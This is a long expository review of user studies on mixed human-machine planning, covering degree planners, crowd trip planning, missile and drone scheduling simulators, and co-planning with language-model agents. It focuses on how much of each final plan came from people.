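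Participants estimated that they spent about 6 minutes on the strategy and 12 on the plan, after 5 minutes studying the problem. The researchers took another 3 minutes on average to translate a strategy. The saving may be smaller than these times suggest, because participants wrote the strategy and the plan in the same session. The phrase "I tried to" sounds like a description of a plan already made, and people who don't have to make a plan might write worse strategies.

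### Drafting a plan of study with iPass

In *RADAR* (Grover, Sengupta and colleagues, 2020), the person writes the plan and the planner helps on request. The researchers first designed a system for fire chiefs but couldn't recruit enough experts to test it, so they built iPass, which helps graduate students at Arizona State University plan their degrees. Among other requirements, a valid plan needs 30 credits, three courses in a specialisation, a suitable committee and a thesis defence in the last semester.

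In one example, a student puts a course on artificial intelligence in the first semester and presses "validate". iPass reports that the student must take Computer Organization first. The student can then press "suggest", and iPass completes the plan, keeping the student's entries in their original order and showing its additions in green. If no valid plan can include all of the student's entries, iPass reports that instead. Students can also ask for an explanation of the suggested plan.

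Grover and colleagues divided 56 students into four groups of 13 to 15. One group had validation, another had suggestions, a third had both, and the control group had neither. Everyone could check whether a plan was valid, but the control group got only a yes-or-no answer. Each student made two plans, with 20 minutes for each.

Only the group with both tools was significantly faster than the control group, although a moderate effect of either tool alone could easily go undetected in groups this small. Many students in the control group never reached a valid plan, and this group had the fewest students who were happy with the result. About half of the students in each group with suggestions were happy with their results.

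Those students asked iPass for suggestions about four times per plan, and they deleted and added many courses. Grover and colleagues infer that the students had preferences that the planner had not been given. On average, each student asked for an explanation less than once.

None of this shows how much of the final plans came from the students. iPass offers to finish a plan even when the student has drafted little of it. In another of the researchers' examples, the student enters only a specialisation, and iPass fills in the courses, the committee and the dissertation. A student who accepted that plan would have contributed one line of it, while one who replaced half the courses would have contributed much more and had a higher edit rate. But counts of added and deleted courses do not show whose courses remained at the end.

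### Crowds that write and a machine that lists gaps

In *Human Computation Tasks with Global Constraints*, Zhang, Law and colleagues describe Mobi, a system for planning day trips that relies on people to suggest activities. The person who wanted the trip described it in ordinary language and set limits, such as exactly one lunch or at least two hours in parks. Paid workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, then built a shared itinerary. They could add activities, edit each other's ideas and change the order.

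Mobi calculates travel times and lists every constraint that the itinerary violates. If the itinerary has no lunch, for instance, Mobi adds a to-do item for one, and a worker decides where to eat. Workers label each activity with its categories, so Mobi can detect a missing lunch from the labels alone.

The researchers posted trips to eight American cities twice, once with the to-do list and once without. With the list, workers met all the stated limits after 16.5 paid tasks on average. Without it, they took at least 39.5, and some itineraries never met all the limits. In Chicago, a worker without the list broke a limit that the itinerary had already met, and it stayed broken for a long time.

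People came up with every activity. In the four itineraries for which Zhang and colleagues give detailed counts, workers suggested 97 activities, 45 of which were in the final versions. Even with the machine's list, people could still criticize the itineraries. One worker, looking at one, asked "why are we eating so much dinner?"

Ten people later used Mobi to plan trips they were actually going to take. They rated the activities 4.03 out of 5 on average, and all said the itinerary met most or all of their requirements. Some complained that the day was too full or involved too much travel across the city, problems they had not thought to rule out. When the researchers added two of these complaints to the to-do lists, workers fixed the problems within a few tasks. Seven of the ten travellers never changed their instructions or added a note, so nearly all the human influence on their plans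 after the initial request came from the workers.

In *AI-MIX*, Manikonda, Chakraborti and colleagues tried a more ambitious kind of criticism, using a planner with a simple model of common activities and what each one requires. If a worker suggested visiting a place, the planner added to-do items about how to get there, the entrance fee and the opening hours. This can catch gaps that the traveller never mentioned, but it creates a lot of work. When the researchers stopped collecting responses, there were 10.5 open items per task, compared with 3.83 in a version that checked only cost and duration.

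Workers acted on only 7 of the planner's 45 criticisms and on none of the 8 from other workers, although both kinds looked the same on the screen. Manikonda and colleagues infer that workers found the planner's comments more useful, but acknowledge that those comments may just have been easier to resolve. The numbers are too small to establish that workers treated the two kinds differently. If every criticism had been equally likely to get a response, there would still have been about a 29% chance that all 8 from other workers went unanswered.

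A later version, described in *Herding the Crowd* (Manikonda, Chakraborti and colleagues, 2017), gave the planner a larger role by having it arrange the crowd's suggestions into a timetable. Ten graduate students contributed to plans with this version and with a simpler one in which people arranged the activities themselves. Another eleven voted without knowing which system had produced which plan, and the machine-arranged plan won seven votes to four. If the voters had picked at random, it would have done at least that well about 27% of the time. One reason people gave for choosing it was "I don't need to think at all", while supporters of the other plan liked its flexibility.

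### What remains of the human input

| What people supply | What remains in the final plan | Human effort |
|---|---|---|
| Goals | The purpose and limits of the plan; the planner can choose all the actions | Setting and adjusting goals, with no need to follow the search |
| A strategy | The general approach, if the planner follows it; 21% to 59% of the actions the person would have chosen | About 11 minutes to study the problem and devise a strategy, plus 3 to translate it |
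| A draft in iPass | The student's entries, unless the student later removes them; the total share is unknown | Up to 20 minutes per plan |
| A crowd's draft in Mobi | All the activities; just under half of those suggested, in the four itineraries with detailed counts | An average of 16.5 small paid tasks to meet the stated limits |

First drafts preserve more detail than goals or strategies, but the table doesn't prove that asking people for a draft makes them more original. Neither iPass nor Mobi was compared with a version that first showed people a complete machine plan. The experiment in which pilots sketched their own routes provides better evidence that drafting changes what people consider, though some of those routes were poor.

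People who draft plans without help make mistakes, but in these experiments the mistakes were mostly of a kind that a program can find without proposing an alternative plan. Students broke degree requirements, participants made arithmetic errors, and crowds forgot a limit or exceeded the time available. People's flight plans were also cheaper than the planner's on all three versions of the problem, so a draft that needs checking may still contain the better approach.

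Mobi is the clearest case for this division of labour, because its to-do list more than halved the work and left every activity to people. The results for iPass are more mixed, because validation alone did not make students significantly faster. With PASSAT's plan sketches, there was a risk that incomplete rules would count against an unusual idea. That risk is smaller with iPass because a university writes down its degree requirements.

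In their comments on iPass, students in the control group wanted to know why their plans had failed, while those who had both validation and suggestions asked for plans that better suited their preferences. Grover and colleagues interpret this as a sign that students began to care about quality once help with the rules meant that a valid plan was no longer hard to produce.

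## Simulator studies of Tomahawk missile planning and drone replanning

Unlike the degree requirements in iPass, which stayed the same while students worked, military operators' orders can change during planning, sometimes with only a minute and a half left. Researchers at MIT and at the Bundeswehr University in Munich studied planning under these conditions in simulators, where they could put different operators through comparable emergencies and log each operator's actions.

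### Matching missiles to missions

Tomahawks are cruise missiles that ships launch at targets on land. Before a strike, an operator pairs each mission with a missile on one of several ships. Boussemart, Donmez and colleagues describe a simulated version of this task, called StrikeView, in *Effects of Time Pressure on the Use of an Automated Decision Support*. Its two hard constraints are that each missile must have the warhead type and the navigation equipment its mission requires. The operator also has ranked preferences. High-priority missions come first, and the missiles should be likely to hit their targets and come from ships due back in port soon.

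Assigning a missile to one mission can limit the choices for another. Suppose mission A needs satellite navigation and mission B needs a system that follows radar images of the target area. One missile has both systems and another has only satellite navigation. If the operator assigns the better-equipped missile to A, the remaining missile can't carry out B. The simulated strikes also had more missions than missiles, so even the best plan left some missions uncovered.

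*Human Supervisory Control Challenges in Network Centric Operations*, by Cummings, Mitchell and Sheridan, compares two displays for this task from earlier work by Bruni and Cummings. One listed the missiles' capabilities and the missions' requirements in detail, and the computer only filtered the lists. The other used a search algorithm to narrow the possibilities and summarised the information graphically. In early tests, military personnel generally agreed that the detailed display caused too much work, but felt that the graphical one gave too little detail to understand the problem. This lack of detail is a particular obstacle to origination, because someone who can see only a summary can reject a match but needs to know which warheads and navigation systems are available to propose a better one.

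A compromise is to let operators guide the search and then edit the result. *Operator Objective Function Guidance for a Real-Time Unmanned Vehicle Scheduling Algorithm* (Clare, Cummings and colleagues, 2012) summarises an earlier resource-allocation experiment in which operators chose and ranked the criteria for a search algorithm and could then adjust its solution by hand. They performed about as well as operators with a more manual interface but needed significantly fewer steps.

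### What people did when their orders changed

StrikeView also let people choose between matching by hand and calling an automatic matcher. The matcher always satisfied the hard constraints but took few of the preferences into account, so its solution was usually not the best one. Boussemart and colleagues analysed data from 16 participants, mostly MIT students, who had five minutes to plan each of two strikes. In one of the strikes, new orders arrived after three and a half minutes and reversed the missions' order of priority, leaving participants 90 seconds to replan.

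The new orders doubled the odds that a participant would call the matcher (95% confidence interval 1.16 to 3.42). For example, if half of the participants would have called it without the new orders, two-thirds would call it with them. Final scores did not differ significantly between the two strikes.

Boussemart and colleagues attribute the extra calls to time pressure. But the new orders also made many existing matches wrong, and people who have to start again might call a matcher even with plenty of time. The experiment cannot separate these explanations because the reversal and the short deadline always occurred together.

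Some participants refused to use the matcher because the training had described it as likely to be suboptimal and they thought they could do better. They seemed to struggle most when the priorities changed. Others said afterwards that they should have used the matcher but had been under too much pressure to think clearly, so manual planning was not always a deliberate decision to stay in control.

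The best score under the new orders came from a participant who accepted the automatic solution as good enough and then changed the assignment of a pair of missiles. This participant had a very low edit rate and originated almost none of the plan, yet outscored everyone who had built more of it by hand. This is only one participant, but the result is a reason not to treat the amount of human work in a plan as a measure of its value.

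Boussemart and colleagues also analysed the order of people's mouse actions. Three sequences covered about 85% of all interactions. In one, people browsed and then created a match by hand. In another, they chose a criterion, called the matcher and evaluated its match. Time pressure did not significantly change how often these sequences appeared. The researchers do not report how many automatic matches remained in the final plans, so the share that people simply accepted is unknown.

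### Redirecting missiles and vetoing launches

Newer Tomahawks can loiter and be sent to a different target in flight, so operators may have to replan for several missiles at once. Cummings and colleagues report an experiment by Cummings and Guerlain in which people supervised 8, 12 or 16 missiles, with a new target every two or four minutes. At both rates, performance and situation awareness were significantly worse with 16 missiles than with 8 or 12, even though the operators made only high-level decisions and did not steer the missiles.

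The simulator measured operators' workload and awareness during such missions by sending them questions through a chat window. Cummings explains in *The Need for Command and Control Instant Message Adaptive Interfaces* that Navy ships already communicated by chat, so the questions were less intrusive than a separate test.

Overloaded operators have a strong reason to accept whatever the machine proposes, and some systems make acceptance the default. Cummings and colleagues cite the Patriot air-defence missile system. Its semi-automatic mode requires an operator to approve each launch, while its automatic mode gives the operator about 15 seconds to veto one. Crews typically left it in automatic mode. Patriots shot down a British Tornado in March 2003 and a US Navy F/A-18 in April.

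Cummings and colleagues attribute these incidents at least partly to a poor understanding of what people can do in a supervisory role. The radar could show false targets, and 15 seconds was not enough time both to rule them out and to check whether an aircraft was friendly. Automation bias may have contributed, but even a sceptical operator would have had only those 15 seconds. In automatic mode, the system launches unless the operator stops it.

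### How the drone scheduler divides the work

MIT's drone experiments used a simulator called OPS-USERS, in which one person supervises several unmanned vehicles. The version that Clare and colleagues describe has two reconnaissance aircraft, a boat and an armed aircraft. The vehicles search for hidden targets, track them and, if the orders allow it, destroy the hostile ones. Only the operator can identify a target or approve a weapon launch.

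The vehicles divide up the tasks by auction. Each vehicle bids for a task according to how much the task would improve its own plan's score, and the highest bidder gets it. If searching a bay would add eight points to the boat's plan and five to an aircraft's, the boat gets the task. The vehicles repeat the process until no two claim the same task.

Operators can create new tasks, such as searching part of the map, and decide which tasks belong in the overall plan, but they cannot assign a task to a particular vehicle. When the scheduler finds a plan that scores at least 5% better than the current one, a button flashes and an alert sounds. The operator can then open a screen that compares the current schedule, the proposed one and a working copy.

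On this screen, the operator can try a "what if" change by dragging an unassigned task into the working copy. The scheduler tries to fit the task in, and the display shows the effect on the rest of the plan, which the operator can then accept or reject. An operator who creates a search task originates a step, while most "what if" changes are modifications, because the task already exists and the operator only wants the plan to include it.

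The working copy starts identical to the scheduler's proposal, so operators edit that new plan rather than the one they had already approved. Given the evidence on anchoring, this could keep their changes close to the proposal, but the experiment did not test other starting points.

### The pace of replanning

In these studies, an operator "replans" by opening the comparison screen, even if the plan doesn't change. The number of replans therefore shows how often operators reviewed plans, but little about how many ideas they contributed.

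In *The Role of Human-Automation Consensus in Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Scheduling*, Cummings, Clare and Hart (2010) tested how often operators should review new plans. The scheduler prompted them every 30, 45 or 120 seconds, but they could also replan whenever they liked. Rapid replanning could cause high workload and made the whole system perform worse. Operators who disagreed with the scheduler about when to consider a new plan also performed worse. Those who ignored its prompts and replanned rapidly at their own pace increased their workload and kept the vehicles from working at full capacity.

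One likely reason is that every review takes the operator away from identifying targets and approving launches, which only the operator can do. The vehicles can swap tasks among themselves without a new plan, so they need less supervision than these reviews provide.

Cummings, Clare and Hart use "consensus" to mean agreement with the prompts about when to look at a plan, so an operator could respond to every prompt and still reject every proposal. The link between consensus and performance is a correlation. People with video-game experience cooperated more with the scheduler and performed better, but they may have been quicker with this sort of interface. Some operators may have replanned constantly because their mission was already going badly.

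An obvious remedy for badly paced prompts is to let operators set the pace. Clare, Maere and Cummings (2012) tested this with 29 people in *Assessing operator strategies for real-time replanning of multiple unmanned vehicles*. Each person flew three 15-minute missions, which started with a prompt every 30, 45 or 120 seconds. Participants could change the interval to anything from one second to six minutes, or switch the prompts off, and they made such changes in 54 of the 87 missions.

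The researchers calculated the average interval for each mission by weighting each setting by the time it was in effect:

average interval = (p₁t₁ + p₂t₂ + …) / T

Here, p is an interval, t is how long the operator kept it, and T is the length of the mission. An operator who kept a 30-second interval for five minutes and a 60-second interval for ten minutes would average 50 seconds. The averages in the table leave out the ten missions in which operators switched off the prompts at some point.

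| Starting interval | Mean of the average intervals | Median | Operators who never changed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 seconds | 65 seconds | 30 seconds | 12 of 29 |
| 45 seconds | 70 seconds | 45 seconds | 13 of 29 |
| 120 seconds | 102 seconds | 93 seconds | 8 of 29 |

The starting interval between prompts strongly influenced the pace operators chose. Performance was significantly lower in missions that started with more frequent prompts, even though every operator could slow the prompts by turning a dial. Operators did use the dial to moderate their workload, but many did not correct a bad default. A system that lets operators control the pace therefore still needs a sensible starting pace.

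### Letting operators change the scheduler's priorities

Operators can influence a plan much more by changing the scheduler's objective function. Clare and colleagues let operators do this during the mission by choosing which of five goals had high priority: covering new ground, carrying out the operator's own search tasks, tracking targets, destroying hostile targets, and saving fuel.

Quantities the operator selected received a weight of 1, and unselected ones received 0.05. Destroying hostile targets, however, had a weight of 0 unless the operator selected it, so that the scheduler would not plan attacks without permission.

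Suppose the scheduler adds up the weighted quantities to choose between two plans. Plan A scores 0.8 for covering ground and 0.3 for tracking, while plan B scores 0.3 and 0.9. If the operator selects only covering ground, A scores higher, 0.815 to 0.345. If the operator selects only tracking, B scores higher, 0.915 to 0.340. If the operator selects both, B scores slightly higher, 1.2 to 1.1. One click can therefore replace the entire plan, even though the operator wrote none of it.

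Thirty people took part, with ten using each version of the interface. One version had a fixed objective function, another let operators select one priority at a time, and the third let them select any combination. Everyone flew two 20-minute missions, one with constant orders and one with orders that changed every five minutes. The changing orders were to explore the area, then search two specific parts of it, then track targets, and finally destroy all hostile ones.

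| | Fixed function | One priority at a time | Any combination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average changes to the priorities per mission | Not possible | 28.3 | 12.4 |
| Reviews in which the operator changed a priority | Not possible | 66.8% | 35.5% |
| Operators who destroyed a target when their orders forbade it | 0 of 10 | 3 of 10 | 0 of 10 |

Overall mission performance did not differ significantly between the three versions. Operators who could select only one priority at a time made more than twice as many changes as those who could combine priorities, but much of the difference probably arose because they had to keep switching priorities to pursue two goals. Four of the ten complained about this in writing.

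Selecting a single priority did help when the orders had one dominant aim. In the first five minutes of the mission with changing orders, when the main job was to find new targets, the single-priority group found significantly more of them than either of the other groups.

The same group's three violations are more worrying. Clare and colleagues suspect that the extra interaction made errors more likely, but they also say that inexperience or poor training could be to blame. Even if the violations had nothing to do with the interface, all three would fall within a single group of ten about 9% of the time, so the pattern is too weak to establish the cause.

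Operators who could combine priorities rated their performance and confidence highest. They were also better than the fixed-function group at updating the identity of unknown targets when new intelligence arrived. Neither the time people spent busy nor their workload ratings differed significantly between the versions. Still, one person with the most flexible version wrote, "I felt like I had to trick it into doing things". The pilots who relaxed a diversion aid's criteria until it recommended their preferred airport had found a similar workaround.

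Clare and colleagues also describe a smaller experiment by Forest and colleagues, in which six people planned drone missions in advance and could sometimes adjust the weights of five factors. An interface without adjustable weights produced the best plans when they were judged only by mission time and the value of the targets. But participants said they had also considered risk, and each had set their own tolerance for it. A participant who accepted a longer mission to avoid danger would therefore have scored worse. Participants gave their highest ratings to the interface that offered the most control.

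### Calling plays

An operator who only sets priorities leaves the method to the scheduler. Miller and colleagues' Playbook lets operators choose a method by calling a named play, as a sports team does. They pick the play from a set of templates for common drone tasks, and the software works out the details. For example, an operator might call a play for watching a road and leave the choice of aircraft and flight paths to the planner.

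Clare and colleagues say that this worked in an experiment but may be too limiting for unpredictable missions. Strenzke and Schulte, in *The MMP*, similarly object that somebody has to define a cooperative manoeuvre as a play before an operator can call it. As with ForMAT's stored plans, some of the human influence then comes from whoever defined the play beforehand.

Calhoun and colleagues designed a more flexible system that let pilots switch between four ways of controlling drones, from manual control to high-level plays. *Supervising and Controlling Unmanned Systems* describes the results as promising but reports that participants wanted to combine several control methods within a single task. Combining them would let an operator call a play and still draw one aircraft's route by hand, which would leave more room for the operator to originate parts of the plan.

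### A German planner that comments on the operator's plan

Strenzke and Schulte's Mixed-initiative Mission Planner (MMP) starts from the operator's own plan. The operator, a transport helicopter commander, also directs three reconnaissance drones that photograph the route and landing sites ahead. The commander gives each drone a series of tasks on a map while two planners run in the background. One completes the commander's unfinished plan to estimate what the commander intends. The other plans the whole mission without using the commander's tasks.

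An assistant program uses these plans to determine when to intervene. It might report that a drone needs another task. The commander can ask for a proposal, then accept or reject it. If the program finds no serious problem, it does not intervene. Unlike the pilots who received automatic route suggestions, the commander can therefore think about the mission before seeing a suggestion.

In *Cooperation of Human and Artificial Intelligence on the Planning and Execution*, Strenzke (2019) tested the system with eight German Army helicopter pilots, who averaged 1,815 flying hours. They followed 55 of 74 pieces of advice and accepted 14 of 17 proposals (82%). Strenzke takes these figures as a sign of high quality, but he also observed that some pilots tended to accept even poor proposals, while others rejected most of them, including helpful ones. The acceptance rate therefore depends on the pilots'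 trust as well as the quality of the proposals.

The pilots preferred small suggestions to complete plans. They rated how much sense each kind of advice made on a scale from −3 to +3. Advice about a single task averaged +1.7, while complete plans averaged +0.3, with wide disagreement among the four pilots who rated them.

The assistant had no significant effect on how well the drones scouted ahead of the helicopter, but pilots reported less time pressure with it and knew more about the drones' upcoming tasks. However, all the missions with the assistant took place in a simulated southern Germany and all those without it in the north. At least the first four pilots also flew the unassisted missions before the assisted ones, so practice may explain some of the improvement.

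### When the cost function penalises a good idea

Strenzke also compared plans that included the pilots' tasks with plans the planner made alone. Over 395 planning requests, the best plans with human input had an average cost of about 4,542, compared with 9 for the planner alone. Lower costs are better, so on these figures the pilots made the plans worse. A good plan could have a cost as low as about −10,000.

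Part of this result follows from the mathematics. Let P be all the valid plans and H the ones that include the pilot's tasks. Since H is a subset of P, the cheapest plan in H can never cost less than the cheapest plan in P:

min cost over H ≥ min cost over P

Human input can therefore lead to a better result in this comparison only by helping the planner find a good plan sooner. Strenzke and Schulte show one case where it did, and the human-guided plan became the better one after 16 seconds. On average, though, the pilots' tasks did not speed up the search.

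The cost function also ignored the probability of unexpected threats, so the planner tended to send as many drones as possible along the helicopter's main route. The pilots usually sent two along the main route and one along an alternative, in case the main route turned out to be dangerous. This is origination in a strong sense, because the pilots prepared a different approach that the cost function rated as wasteful. The precaution was sensible, since the simulated missions included threats to landing sites and flight corridors, but Strenzke does not measure how often the third drone saved time or reduced danger.

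The planner also made mistakes that pilots could spot immediately. In some missions, its plan had the troops walk to their target without the helicopter ever picking them up. The model allowed marching but penalized it heavily, and the planner had not found a better-scoring plan in time. The plan was therefore valid, and the pilots could not tell why it had gone wrong. The developers later limited how far troops could march.

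Pilots said they planned around critical decisions, such as which landing site to use, and would have liked to keep alternative plans for each drone. The interface stored only one plan, so they had to remember any alternatives.

### Which changes improved the mission

Frequent prompts increased the number of reviews and lowered performance. Operators made more changes when restricted to one priority, but the mission did not improve overall. When they could combine priorities, they made fewer changes without harming the mission. The experiments mostly counted how often people intervened, not whether they introduced a different approach, so the results don't show that original human ideas are harmful.

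Many experiments give people little opportunity to improve on the machine's plans. In six (35%) of the studies reviewed in *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance*, participants responded to proposals from the automation. In several of these, they chose the best plan for a group of unmanned vehicles. Such studies can measure how well people judge the machine's proposals, but not whether they would have thought of a better one.

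Ameri, Miloradović and colleagues tested human drafts more directly in *Interplay of Human and AI Solvers on a Planning Problem*. Sixteen people had four to ten minutes to plan each mission, dividing 10 to 32 tasks among two to four underwater drones. They wrote a plan from scratch for half of the missions and improved an existing one for the other half. An algorithm then tried to improve the human plans, and also worked alone from random starting plans. The best results came when people produced a few solutions first and the algorithm then improved them.

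The combined method had a time advantage because the algorithm alone always ran for less time than people had to draft their plans. Participants could also check how far their plan was from the best one the algorithm had found in two hours, a comparison that would not be available in a real mission. The scenario did not change while they worked, so the experiment supports drafting plans before a mission more than making new ones during it.

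## User studies of planning with language models

In the underwater-drone experiment by Ameri and colleagues, the best plans came from people writing drafts and an algorithm improving them. Systems based on language models usually reverse the order. The model drafts a plan, the operator edits it, and an agent (a language model that can use tools, such as a web browser or a program that runs code) carries it out. Developers call this co-planning.

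### How co-planning works

In *Magentic-UI*, Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues (2025) describe a typical system they built at Microsoft. The operator types a request, and if it is unclear, the agent asks a question. The agent then writes a plan as a list of steps in ordinary language. The operator can edit the steps directly, ask for changes in a chat window, or have the agent write a new plan. The agent starts work only after the operator accepts the plan.

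Suppose someone asks for a laptop charger and the plan begins with a search on Amazon. An operator who knows that the manufacturer sells the official charger only on its own website can change that step. The request was clear enough, but the agent lacked a fact about how best to carry it out. The change counts as a modification under the definitions used for planning, although it also gives the planner new information.

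Mozannar and colleagues considered writing plans as computer programs, which would have been more flexible but harder for people to understand. Other systems draw the plan as a graph, in which boxes represent steps and arrows show which results each step needs. In either form, the aim is to find misunderstandings early, because an agent's work may take from a few minutes to several hours.

### What researchers changed in Cocoa's plans

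*Cocoa* (Feng, Pu and colleagues, 2026) puts co-planning into a document editor for scientists. A researcher highlights a question in their project notes, and the agent proposes several plans. After choosing one, the researcher can edit it and assign each step to the agent or to themselves. They can run the steps one at a time and correct the results along the way, for example by removing irrelevant papers from a search.

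Sixteen doctoral and postdoctoral researchers tried Cocoa on open questions from their own projects. They also used the same GPT-4o agent through an ordinary chat window, and spent about 25 minutes with each system.

| Event in Cocoa | Count | As a share of the 86 completed steps |
|---|---|---|
| Researcher edited a step | 28 | 32.6% |
| Researcher reassigned a step | 15 | 17.4% |
| Researcher added a step | 12 | 14.0% |
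| Researcher deleted a step | 4 | 4.7% |
| Cocoa replanned after an edit | 14 | Not applicable |

Feng and colleagues conclude that people accepted most of the proposed steps unchanged. Their paper's text gives the correct figure for edited steps, 32.6%, but its table has 36.5%.

The twelve added steps provide the closest estimate in these studies of the share of steps that people originated. If the researchers completed all twelve, they originated about 14% of the steps they ran, or less than one step each. This could be an underestimate, because an edit can replace the whole idea behind a step. In the paper's running example, an imaginary researcher rewrites a step so that the agent looks for prominent authors first. When an edit like this makes the later steps incoherent, Cocoa deletes them and writes new ones. The log would then contain one edit, even though the researcher's idea redirected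 the rest of the plan.

Reassignments are also hard to interpret. Most participants gave every step to the agent, including the higher-level steps that Cocoa assigned to the user by default, so many of the 15 reassignments probably reduced the human share of the work. Some participants were curious about what the agent would do, and one said they didn't have enough time to do the steps themselves. The counts also omit the initial choice between plans, which may have mattered more than any later edit.

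Participants spent 33.6% of their time inspecting output in Cocoa, compared with 54.1% in the chat window. They spent more time correcting the agent's results (15.2% compared with 3.1%), but planning time did not differ significantly. They found Cocoa easier to steer but did not rate its results as significantly more useful. Feng and colleagues interpret these results as a shift from passive reading to active engagement. But people also notice mistakes while inspecting output, and the experiment did not measure whether participants missed more mistakes when using Cocoa.

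Seven of the sixteen participants then used Cocoa in their own work for a week and kept more steps for themselves, including strategic decisions, experiments, close reading and working out what was new about a project. One participant often kept the last step, which concerned the main innovation, because "no one has [done it] before so I don't trust the agent".

The seven participants had agreed to continue, so they may have liked Cocoa more than the others did. Feng and colleagues also give no counts for the week. Still, the change suggests that a 25-minute session can make people seem more willing to delegate than they would be in their own work. Some participants wanted to keep old steps that Cocoa had replaced. Feng and colleagues suggest letting plans branch, which would help people keep alternatives, as the German helicopter pilots also wanted to do.

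### Repairing faulty plans

In the Cocoa study, nobody knew in advance which steps needed changing. In *How to Steer Your Multi-Agent System*, He, Kim and colleagues (2026) instead gave thirteen people from an industrial research laboratory plans that could contain mistakes, and asked them to repair the plans and find the right answer. One question was how many chapters the *Harry Potter* books have on average. The plans appeared as graphs in a system called AMBIPOM.

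Each person answered four questions with basic tools and four with advanced ones. The basic tools let them edit the graph by hand or write a comment that the model used to revise the whole plan. The advanced tools also let them comment on a selected part of the plan and have the model split or merge steps.

People made slightly better plans with the basic tools than with the advanced ones, although the researchers had expected the opposite. They found the right answer in 37 of 52 attempts (71.2%) with the basic tools and 33 of 52 (63.5%) with the advanced ones. The average plan scores were 2.904 and 2.808 out of 3. These differences are too small to show that the advanced tools made the results worse, and people found editing the graph less mentally demanding with them.

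The participants sent the model 178 text messages, 169 of which told it what to change, for example to split a step in two. The other nine mainly described a problem and asked for a correction. People therefore usually specified the change, even when the model rewrote the plan. But the two categories don't separate requests to add a missing step from requests to reword an existing one, so they can't be used to count how often people originated a step.

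A correct instruction can also fail to produce a working plan. Zeyu He and colleagues tested this without human participants by damaging correct plans in 1,150 ways and giving a model instructions for undoing the damage. The table shows how often the revised plans gave the right answer to arithmetic problems, excluding revisions that did not fit back into the plan.

| What the model revised | All types of repair | Adding a missing step |
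|---|---|---|
| The whole plan | 84.0% | 86.0% |
| A selected part, without seeing the rest | 54.5% | 12.8% |
| A selected part, with the whole plan in view | 65.7% | 37.8% |

The middle row corresponds to the targeted comments in AMBIPOM, where the model saw only the selected part. An operator could think of the right step and still end up with a plan that didn't work. Revising the whole plan was more reliable in this test, but it could change parts the operator wanted to keep. One participant compared whole-plan revision to "rolling a dice" and worried that it would ruin the plan.

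At first, people often recalculated numbers and looked at intermediate results, but later in the sessions they accepted answers that merely looked plausible. Zeyu He and colleagues attribute this decline in checking to fatigue, which is believable because the study took each person 70 to 171 minutes. They do not report how many checks people made, so the size of the decline is unknown. Accepting an answer near the end of a long session is probably weaker evidence of agreement than accepting one near the beginning.

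### Editing good plans and bad ones

*Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) tested whether people should intervene in the plan, in its execution, or in both. The researchers recruited people online for six simulated everyday tasks and, after exclusions, analysed the results of 248. Of the four groups of 60 to 64 people, one could edit the model's plan, one could correct or replace each action as the agent carried out the plan, one could do both, and one could do neither.

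Three of the model's plans were correct and three were faulty. The researchers scored each plan from 1 to 5 before and after editing. They also asked participants whether they trusted the plan to produce a correct outcome, and counted trust as appropriate only if the plan scored 5.

| Task | Score of the model's plan | Average scores in the two groups that could edit | Participants whose trust matched the score, across all four groups |
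|---|---|---|---|
| Currency exchange | 2 | 2.3 and 2.4 | 11–27% |
| Credit card payment | 3 | 2.9 and 2.9 | 11–21% |
| Television repair | 3 | 2.7 and 2.9 | 3–10% |
| Alarms | 5 | 4.3 and 4.8 | 80–97% |
| Flights | 5 | 4.6 and 4.8 | 82–90% |
| Trip to Japan | 5 | 4.7 and 4.6 | 75–85% |

Editing significantly improved only the currency plan. The model had put two transactions into one step, but the agent could carry out only one action per step. Nobody completed both transactions without editing the plan, and only 10% to 13% of people in the groups that could edit completed both. Most people apparently did not notice the problem or did not know how to fix it.

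The repair plan and all three correct plans became significantly worse on average. Edits could not raise the score of a plan that already had a 5, the maximum. But editing the alarm plan also led to worse results when the agent set the alarms. It set them correctly for 95% and 89% of people in the groups that could not edit the plan, but for only 75% and 82% in the groups that could.

Of the 121 people who could edit, 104 changed at least one plan. Participants used the delete button 394 times, the add button 183 times and the split button 126 times. They had 726 plans, so they added about one step for every four plans. Gaole He and colleagues do not report what the new steps contained or how many stayed in the final plans. Someone who deleted a step and retyped it in different words would have added a step without contributing a new idea.

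In a study by Gaole He and colleagues, people's trust in a language model's plans matched the plans' scores only about half the time, whether or not they could edit the plans. Someone who trusted all six plans would have done equally well, because three were correct. The researchers suggest that plausible, well-organised plans misled people.

That explanation fits the currency task, but the measure was unfair to participants in two others. The credit card plan scored 3, yet the fully automatic agent completed that task correctly 78% of the time. The travel plan scored 5, but the agent usually chose an itinerary that contradicted the request, and only 6% of the fully automatic runs were correct. A participant who trusted the credit card plan and distrusted the travel plan would have been right about the likely outcomes, but the researchers would have counted both answers as mistakes.

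The travel task also shows a limit of editing plans in advance. The mistake appeared only when the agent chose an itinerary, so participants could not have found it in the plan. Letting them intervene during execution raised the success rate from 6% or less to about 22%.

The agent ran on GPT-3.5-turbo, which was already an old model when the study appeared. Zeyu He and colleagues later asked several models to plan for the same 200 questions. GPT-3.5 Turbo produced 67 faulty or unreadable plans, while the newer GPT-5-mini produced 5. People working with current models should therefore have fewer mistakes to repair, which makes the harm their edits can do to good plans more relevant. But the six tasks in the earlier study had answers that the researchers could mark as right or wrong. In a task that depends more on personal taste, the same edits might have made the plans better for their users.

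### Simulated users and real ones

The most impressive figure for Magentic-UI comes from an evaluation without human participants. Mozannar and colleagues tested it on 162 questions from GAIA, a set of research problems that can require web searches and work with files. The agent solved 30.3% alone and 51.9% with help from a simulated user, another language model. The researchers gave the simulated user notes on each question, including a human-written plan for solving it.

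This shows that an agent can make good use of a well-informed helper, but it does not measure what an ordinary user would contribute, since few users start with a written solution. A simulated user that ran on a stronger model but had no notes raised the success rate to 42.6%. Both simulated users could comment on the plan, help when the agent got stuck, and answer the question if the agent failed to. The simulated user with notes supplied the final answer in 18% of the tasks, so better planning can account for only part of the improvement.

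Mozannar and colleagues also observed twelve real users, who supervised three tasks at once. The tasks were to order a pizza, collect tuna recipes from a website and compare ticket prices for an aquarium. Participants often edited the plans, usually to add personal preferences, and one found this easier than writing a plan. Three were disappointed that the agent did not follow their changes. The researchers do not report how many steps people changed.

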